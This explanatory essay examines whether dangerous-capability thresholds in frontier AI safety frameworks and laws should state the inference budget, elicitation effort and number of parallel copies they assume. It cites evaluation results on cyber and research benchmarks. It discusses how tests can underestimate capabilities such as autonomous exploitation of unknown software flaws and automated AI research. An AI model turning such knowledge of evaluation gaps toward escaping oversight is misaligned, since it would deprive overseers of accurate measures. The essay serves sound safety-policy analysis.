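# Should dangerous-capability thresholds state the compute, effort and number of copies they assume?

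## What is a capability threshold, and what does a claim about capability leave out?

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that an AI model might have. Once a model has that ability, its developer must apply stated safeguards. Thresholds cover abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The companies that build the most advanced models set out their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these in late 2023, and more than a dozen developers have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

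The promises have an if-then form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical one: if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will strengthen its security, control how it releases the model and monitor its use in real time. The Frontier Model Forum defends this structure on the grounds that a developer that commits to a response in advance does not have to pay for safeguards years too early, and has less excuse for introducing them late.

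Applying a threshold then requires a way to tell whether a model has the ability. A model's success at a hard task can vary with how much computation it may use while working, how skilfully people set it up, and how many copies run. If a threshold names only the ability, somebody has to choose these conditions later, and different people may choose differently.

### From a described ability to a safeguard

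A developer starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model, by what steps, and where they would currently get stuck. A model ability that would get them past that point is a candidate for a threshold. The developer writes the ability down and then needs a test for it, called an evaluation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the common kinds of testing. The kind that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more thorough approach tests for one particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as laboratory work in biology. The kind that takes the most resources simulates a large part of the attack. For cyber threats, that can mean letting a model work unsupervised in a software test environment to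 see whether it discovers new vulnerabilities and builds working attacks on them.

Assessors have to turn a score on a set of exercises into a statement about what the model would let people do in the world, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the hardest parts of the work. They compare the score with what human experts achieve, ask whether a weak result reflects a weak model or a poor test, and add a margin for error. Developers can also act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers introduced heightened safeguards in 2025 because new models had set off early-warning alerts, or because they could not rule out that more testing would show a model had crossed the threshold.

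The developer then applies safeguards, such as tighter protection against theft of the model, limits on who may use it, and filters on what it will answer. Many frameworks also require a decision on whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. The developer faces that decision only after concluding that the model has the ability, and assumptions about computation, effort and copies matter most in reaching that earlier conclusion.

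### Capability, training compute and risk

AI policy uses two other kinds of threshold, and since one of them also counts computation, it is easily confused with the subject here.

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept such thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Developers can count and forecast the operations early on, but the count is a very imperfect proxy for danger. *Intolerable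 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data or a better design can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The count also leaves out computation used after training, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* discusses how people can keep improving a finished model's results by using more computation to run it.

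A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is tolerable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI version, in which a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of threshold but also the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. They advise using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then basing most decisions on capability.

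Capability thresholds are also the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The report calls them an effective compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than training compute is and easier to measure than risk.

An estimate of risk would have to account for how many attackers could afford to run the model long enough to get a result. When a company compromises by using a described ability instead, that factor is hidden unless someone writes down the assumption. A description such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws" is also less precise than a count of operations, because "can" doesn't specify how much compute or effort the model needs.

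### What one sentence leaves open

A claim about capability might read, "the model can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help". Unknown flaws, which security specialists call zero-days, are errors that a software's makers have not discovered, and exploiting one means using it to break in or take control. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects company thresholds, including a longer sentence of this type from OpenAI's framework. A tester who has settled which software counts and how to confirm that an exploit works still needs answers to seven more questions before she can run the test.

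- How much may the model read and write in one attempt? An attempt is one independent run at the task, from start to success or stop. Models handle text in tokens, which are word fragments, and the token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt.
- How many attempts does it get? A model that usually fails may still succeed once in fifty tries, which is why testers sometimes report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
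- How often must it succeed? "Can" might mean once ever, half the time, or nearly always, and it might mean on one target or on most of them.
- How long may it take? If the search lasts a year, the software's owner may find and repair the flaw first.
- What tools does it have? A bare model only produces text. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a program, look at the result and try something else.
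- How hard have people worked to bring the ability out? Elicitation is the name for that work, and it covers prompts, tools, software and further training.
- How many copies run at once? Parallel instances are copies of one model running at the same time, whether separately or in coordination.

Tokens, attempts and copies are all ways of spending inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Tokens are a convenient but approximate unit for it, since a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. The token count also depends on what the tester includes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes, as well as its intermediate reasoning. Counting only the written output would give a much smaller figure for the same run.

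The phrase "without human help" rules out a person stepping in during the run. It is unclear whether it also rules out having engineers spend three months building the scaffold beforehand, which an attacker could also do.

### Success as a function

The point is easier to see in symbols. Let S be the rate at which a model succeeds at some defined task. Then

S = S(model, B, E, N)

where B is the inference budget that each copy may spend, over all its attempts, E is the elicitation effort, with tools and scaffold included, and N is the number of parallel instances. The total budget is B × N. Elapsed time needs no symbol of its own, because it follows roughly from B and the speed at which a copy works. N does need one. If a copy gets through 100 tokens a second, a single copy needs about 116 days for a billion tokens, while a thousand copies with a million tokens each are done in under three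 hours. The total is the same, but a thousand short searches may not find what one long search would, so S can differ as well as the time.

A yes-or-no threshold then requires four values. The model is over the line if

S(model, B₀, E₀, N₀) ≥ S₀

and without B₀, E₀, N₀ and S₀ the inequality has no answer. Jackson and colleagues make a related complaint about industry thresholds, which often fail to clarify whether they assess the model's raw capability or the capability in combination with its surroundings, the skill of the user for instance. On the notation above, the model alone has no success rate at all.

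Whether a system can find unknown flaws depends on the budget B, even though people ordinarily say that someone can swim without stating a distance. If B is unlimited, almost anything "can" find them. A simple program that typed out every possible string of characters up to some length, and tried each one on the target, would eventually hit on an exploit if one that short existed. If the claim instead requires success on the first attempt, every time, within a few thousand tokens, it may be true of nothing. Everyone who uses the phrase has some budget between these extremes in mind, but not necessarily the same one.

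METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a simpler version of the function in a note on metrics. It writes an agent's score as s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time used. Most evaluations fix x and report the score, but one can also fix a target score and find the smallest x that reaches it. A threshold could take either form: "succeeds half the time on a budget of B₀" or "needs no more than B₀ to succeed half the time". The two are equivalent as long as a larger budget never makes a model do worse.

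The note also describes when the omission is harmless. A capability curve plots S against the inference compute that the model may use. If the curve flattens early, any reasonable budget gives nearly the same score, so a threshold loses little by leaving B out. If the curve is still climbing at the largest budget anyone has tried, a single score reflects the budget at which the tester stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same criticism of single numbers, because they don't show how much compute an agent may spend before stopping. The case for stating B therefore depends on evidence about the shape of these curves, and the same is true for E and N.

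E is harder to state than B or N. A tester can count B and N, but elicitation is a collection of techniques with no natural unit. Staff hours or spending on further training would be rough measures, though a team with a good idea may get better results than a larger team without one. A threshold that stated E would probably have to describe a procedure. E and B also overlap. Making many attempts and keeping the best uses budget, but METR notes that one can equally regard it as a way of eliciting the model. And if a scaffold cannot condense earlier work, the model will be unable to use a large budget. In that case, McFadyen and colleagues warn, a plateau may result from the test setup and be weak evidence about the model.

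The function leaves out some things that matter. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish gains from inference compute, gains from tools and scaffolds, and what they call asset gain, which is the extra ability that comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as a government's secret file of software vulnerabilities. No pre-release test can set that variable properly. They also think a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to determine, and report that developers increasingly ask what an actor "with given resources" could elicit over a given timespan. That question already includes B, E and N but doesn't specify the actor.

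### The definition and the protocol

The missing values could go in the threshold definition or in the evaluation protocol. The threshold definition is the sentence in the framework that triggers the developer's duty. The evaluation protocol is the set of instructions for the test, which specify the token budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold, whether the model is told that an answer was wrong, and when the run ends. Every test has a protocol, even if nobody publishes it, so the tester always chooses B, E and N.

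A developer might define a capability threshold without numbers, then test for it with a protocol that allows two million tokens per attempt. If the model fails, the developer has learned only that it did not succeed within two million tokens, in that scaffold and in that number of attempts. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, the developer must judge what a larger budget would have added, and an outsider who reads only the framework cannot check that judgement. If the definition specified ten million tokens, anyone who read both the framework and the protocol could see that the same failed test was incomplete.

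The case for putting these numbers in the protocol instead of the definition is that tools and techniques improve quickly, and a protocol is easier to update than a public promise. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might treat results as valid for a limited time. But a protocol that is easy to update also lets a developer settle the numbers after seeing the model, when it has a commercial reason to prefer small ones. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing risk thresholds in advance guards against motivated reasoning about what level of risk is acceptable, and the same argument seems to apply to budgets.

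A framework can also commit the developer to kinds of elicitation without saying how much of each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' frameworks against a list of criteria, discusses one that promises prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. The graders gave this framework 50% on the elicitation criterion, objecting that nothing in it tied these techniques to the effort real attackers would make.

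## What do current frameworks and laws say about these resources?

Current thresholds leave out most of these resources. No definition in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gives a token budget, a number of attempts or a percentage success rate. A few definitions limit cost or time, and most of those are about automating AI research. The definitions for cyberattacks contain no figures.

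The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, has two levels of threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself at each threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

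The table shows what each definition contains. A dash means that the definition gives neither a figure nor a description. The rows for Google DeepMind cover only cyberattacks and AI research.

| Threshold | Inference cost | Elicitation effort | Copies | Elapsed time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | – | tools and equipment | – | – | – |
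| OpenAI, cyber, High | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | – | "tool-augmented" | – | – | "many" systems |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | – | – | as if one assistant per researcher | – | – |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | – | – | – | a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | – |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | a team with "millions of dollars" for everything | – | – | – | – |
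| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, automated research, by replacing staff | competitive, "within a factor of 5" | – | enough to replace all research staff | – | full replacement |
| Anthropic, automated research, by acceleration | – | – | – | two years' progress in one | – |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | about the same as the human team, all included | – | enough to replace a team | – | full automation |
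| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | – | – | – | substantially faster than in the past | – |

Five of the fourteen rows contain only dashes. The elicitation column has two entries, and both only mention tools. Four rows contain numbers, and three of those concern AI research, probably because the developer is also the user there. It can write what its own researchers cost and how fast its models improved in the past into a definition, but for a cyberattack it would have to guess the attacker's budget.

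### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with tools but without human intervention, it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI commits to halting further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so deciding that a model fits this wording could stop a training programme.

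The word "many" requires broad success but doesn't set a rate. The number of copies and the time allowed therefore matter, but the definition states neither. If "many" means thirty systems and a model needs a month of continuous work to break into each, one copy would take two and a half years, and by then the owners might have repaired the first flaws. Thirty copies working in parallel would take a month. The definition fits both cases, though they pose very different threats.

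"Tool-augmented" is similarly vague. It allows the model a scaffold, but a scaffold could be an afternoon's work or the product of a large engineering team. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had met this threshold, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as having the ability "with the right tools and access", again without giving an amount.

OpenAI's High threshold comes closer to mentioning cost. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model that can find such vulnerabilities but costs far more than hiring specialists may not remove a bottleneck. But skilled attackers are scarce, and a group that cannot recruit them may be willing to pay well above their wages for a model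 that does the same job. OpenAI does not give a price at which the bottleneck counts as removed.

OpenAI does consider cost earlier in its process, when it decides which capabilities to track. It asks whether a harm would be new, and it counts a harm as new if nobody could previously achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of about 2021. Making an existing attack much cheaper can therefore create a new danger under this test. But OpenAI's cyber definitions don't specify the scale, the actor or the cost.

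In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers and describes them as "measurable thresholds". Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the High definition and adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations", which at least suggests an attacker with limited money. The examples for Tier 2 mention consistent performance and campaigns that are either long and stealthy or short and aggressive. The document gives no figures for the consistency of the performance, the length of the campaigns or the size of the organizations.

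Google DeepMind's cyber threshold no longer includes a cost figure. The second version of its framework, from February 2025, set the threshold at help that cut the overall cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. A tester could have tried to apply this by comparing the cost of an attack with the model, including its inference compute, with the cost of the same attack without it. The third version instead sets the threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This is close to a risk threshold, and it shares the problem Koessler and colleagues identified, that nobody can yet estimate such harm reliably. Any estimate would also need an assumption about what attackers can spend, and the definition doesn't include one.

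Anthropic's current table has no threshold for cyberattacks. A model could cheaply find large numbers of unknown software flaws without that ability alone meeting any of the table's four thresholds.

### Automating AI research

Definitions of dangerous capability in AI research include resources in several ways. OpenAI bases its High threshold for self-improvement on a model's effect on the company. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

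OpenAI's threshold compares a model's impact to that of giving every OpenAI researcher an engineer as an assistant. It doesn't specify a number of copies, but whether a model meets it depends on how many OpenAI can run. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers but could afford to run only fifty copies of a model that can do an engineer's work, the model would be unlikely to have the impact of 1,000 assistants. A cheaper model with the same skill might, because OpenAI could run more copies. The requirement also grows as OpenAI hires more researchers.

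OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no figures. The second uses elapsed time. An improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model must take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

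Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define a capability threshold partly by cost. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, with "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

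These limits differ. If a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year and models could do all the same work for $3 billion, the models would cross Anthropic's threshold on the natural reading of its wording, since they cost less than five times as much as the people. They probably would not cross Google DeepMind's, because three times the cost is hard to call comparable. The definitions also differ in scope, since Anthropic's covers a whole research staff and Google DeepMind's covers any single team.

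A separate limit on copies is less necessary because the cost limit covers total spending. If replacing the staff takes 10,000 copies, their combined cost has to fit within the limit. It is less clear which other costs count. Anthropic does not specify whether to include the salaries of the engineers who build the scaffold, or the computation that experiments would use no matter who ran them. The term "all-inclusive" suggests that Google DeepMind would also count setup costs, but it leaves unclear how to spread a one-off expense over later years.

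In the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, the highest threshold for AI research described full automation of the research pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs". From the second version onwards, costs comparable to human labor were enough. The newer limit should trigger safeguards earlier, because models usually become able to do a job at some price before they can do it cheaply. Removing the word "fraction" may have mattered as much as any change in how the threshold describes the ability.

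Anthropic's threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Making two years of that progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

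It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the doubling, rather than more staff, more computation or general productivity. OpenAI's time-based test requires that the model cause the improvement, but gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of a larger computing cluster.

A test based on an observed result requires fewer assumptions about resources than one based on what a model "can" do. If progress has already doubled, the company has chosen its budget, scaffold and number of copies, so nobody needs to assume them. But the warning comes late, and OpenAI calls its own time-based test a "lagging indicator". Anthropic tries to avoid the delay by including an expected doubling, but to forecast one it has to judge how much computation its models will receive.

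### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons requires a model to give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. OpenAI compares this with what the novice could do given "unlimited access" to the tools available in 2021. The definition states what access the novice has without the model, but not how many questions she may ask the model, how long she may work with it or how often she must succeed.

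Leaving out token counts may matter less for laboratory work than for cybersecurity. A novice who asks a model for help in the laboratory is limited by her time, skill and equipment. Her conversation also uses little computation compared with a month of automated searching for software flaws. This argument is weaker for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes a model connected to equipment that completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle by itself.

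Anthropic describes the user in more detail. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to a "well-resourced team" that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. A footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

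This is the closest any of the misuse thresholds comes to stating a budget. It still allows a wide range of inference compute, because the same money also has to cover staff, materials and a laboratory. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, $1 million would buy 100 billion tokens and $10,000 would buy a billion. A programme of the size Anthropic describes could spend either amount on the model.

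Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no such footnote. It covers significant help to individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

### Limits that Anthropic once stated

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a limit on elicitation in its definition of ASL-3, one of its AI Safety Levels (graded sets of safeguards). An ASL-3 model was one that had a dangerous ability immediately, or would have it after additional post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. For one of the two ways to qualify, early signs of an ability to replicate autonomously, the policy also set a success rate of 50% across a set of tasks.

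The 1% limit gave testers a number for E, the elicitation effort. For a model that cost $100 million to train, they had to consider improvements costing up to $1 million. But the limit depended on the developer's spending, so it would rise to $10 million for a $1 billion model even if attackers had no more money to spend. It also covered only the work of improving the model, not the computation the model might then use in an attack. The current policy has no equivalent limit.

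Anthropic's early policy also expected its evaluations to establish a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further increases in scale. In an October 2024 review, a year into the policy, the company admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it could not make such predictions with confidence using its techniques (policy version history, Anthropic 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in steps). Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

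Both sides of the argument about stating numbers can cite this episode. Without a stated margin, Anthropic would have had nothing specific to fall short of, and outsiders might not have learned of the problem. But the margin required more precision than the science could provide, and Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a similar view of the 2026 rewrite as a whole, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

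From March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, without a stated cost. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Stating a cost would not have removed all of that subjectivity, because the testers would still have had to decide what counts as entry-level work.

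Companies can make definitions more exact within weeks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These differ because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Anthropic published a clearer definition on 2 April.

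### Who chooses the missing values?

OpenAI asks its testers to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model, rather than giving them a budget. This means using the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testers should also account for fine-tuning, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model themselves.

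This standard would determine the budget if OpenAI stated what the adversary could spend, but it doesn't, and the cyber definitions don't mention an adversary at all. Specifying the most capable settings doesn't determine the budget either, because a user can run a model on those settings once or ten thousand times. The instruction gives more guidance on the quality of elicitation than on the amount of inference compute.

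OpenAI also tells its testers to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This caution partly makes up for the missing numbers, but what testers can rule out still depends on the resources they assume.

The decision then goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group receives results from automated tests for which OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds", or scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework describes these scores but doesn't list them, and the group combines them with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor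 but underspecified.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated back to 2023. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published. OpenAI has meanwhile changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development and the introduction of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds for the industry that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

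Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it explicitly leaves that choice until later. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a separate section on capability assessment, with a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one and a decision. Version 3.4 has no such section but requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must present its evaluations and explain its reasoning. The list of required contents includes results but does not mention token budgets, attempts or copies. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

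The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives evaluators more direction. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities and matches what realistic misusers could achieve. Examples in the Code include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and adjustments to test-time (inference) compute. Evaluation teams must have enough compute for long runs, parallel execution and repeated tests.

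The Code also lists a model's scalability, for example its ability to run in parallel, as a source of systemic risk. A signatory that tested a single copy on a small budget would therefore have trouble arguing that it had considered the risks the Code describes.

Even so, the Code does not specify an amount for any of these resources. Each signatory writes its own risk tiers, which under the Code must be measurable but need not state the compute, effort or number of copies they assume. OpenAI wrote the three cyber tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the Code. The duty to elicit capability well therefore applies to the evaluation protocol, and the threshold definition can stay the same.

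### Laws that count training compute

The laws that use a training-compute threshold impose no duties based on the amount of inference compute. The AI Act's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations covers computation intended to improve a model before deployment. Its recitals give pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as examples, so running an existing model to produce training data for a new one can count towards the new model's total. A customer's use of the finished model does not count, even if the customer runs it for a year on a hacking task.

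California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is similar. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses training compute to identify frontier models. Under all three laws, the number of copies being run does not affect a model's training total.

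The Californian law affects capability thresholds indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement. The law's training-compute figure helps determine which companies must publish a framework, but the companies decide whether the thresholds in it mention inference compute.

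One provision of the AI Act could take more account of how people run a model. It lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The criteria the Commission can consider include the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access, but the Act sets no minimum value for any of these.

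## How far does measured capability rise with a larger inference budget?

How far capability rises depends heavily on the task. On hard medical questions, models that receive several hundred times the usual number of tokens score less than one point higher. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models in one analysis were still improving as they approached a limit of 50 million tokens. Stating the budget therefore matters more in a threshold for cyberattacks than in one for answering questions.

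McFadyen and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models. These are the seven benchmarks, with the token budget for one attempt:

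- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer (10 million tokens).
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering problems (30 million).
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems (10 million).
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many academic fields (5 million).
- HealthBench: 100 hard conversations about health, which an AI judge marks against criteria written by doctors (10 million).
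- Capture-the-flag challenges: 71 hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text (50 million).
- The Last Ones: one simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps (100 million).

On the first five benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the only feedback after each answer was that it had been saved. In the other five, the feedback showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up. An attempt ended if the model gave the same answer three times in a row. On the two cyber benchmarks, models made five attempts per task, and the feedback always showed when they had succeeded.

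McFadyen and colleagues used one basic scaffold for all five main benchmarks, keeping it simple so that others could reproduce the work. They regard their scores as a lower bound. A better scaffold might raise them, and might also change which benchmarks benefit from more tokens.

### How to read a capability curve

The study's capability curves come from recording when each attempt first succeeds. Let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i, which on most benchmarks is 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. With a budget of t tokens, the attempt's score is

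Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the capability curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 2 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and two never do. The curve stays at zero below 2 million tokens, then rises to 20% at 2 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 30 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would report a 40% success rate.

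A curve of this kind can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring favors the model when it gets no feedback, since a user would probably take its first or last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro.

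To judge whether a curve is still rising when the test stops, the study measures its slope over the final doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here "cap" means the largest budget tested. Dividing the gain from a doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, gives the gain from a tenfold increase. For example, if a model's score rises from 40% to 43% when the budget doubles from 25 million to 50 million tokens, the slope is 3 / 0.3, or about ten percentage points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, a budget of 500 million tokens would raise the score to about 53%.

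McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one percentage point per tenfold increase in inference budget as a plateau. A curve therefore counts as "still rising" if it gains about 0.3 points in the final doubling. With 71 hacking challenges and five attempts at each, that takes only two more successes. All ten models were still rising by this standard, but this doesn't establish how much more they would have gained with a larger budget.

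### Where more tokens helped

The table compares the study's largest budget with the largest one that published evaluations typically use. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain, in points | Approximate gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
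| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores rose 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, partly because FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold while SWE-Bench Pro's less than doubled. Per tenfold increase in budget, FrontierMath's gain is about 12 times as large. TerminalBench looks almost flat in the third column but nearly as steep as FrontierMath in the fourth. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

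The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the gain varied widely between models (11.7 ± 11.0) and, with only twelve problems, each one is worth more than eight points. A higher token cap might not have added much, since only about 6% of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. The rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

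AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports a much larger gain for software engineering, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures are compatible because AISI measures the gain from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million. Most of the improvement on these two benchmarks comes before the point where published tests usually stop.

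Readers of published results often can't tell where on the curve a score lies. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, including companies' own model announcements, and found that 42 did not give a token budget.

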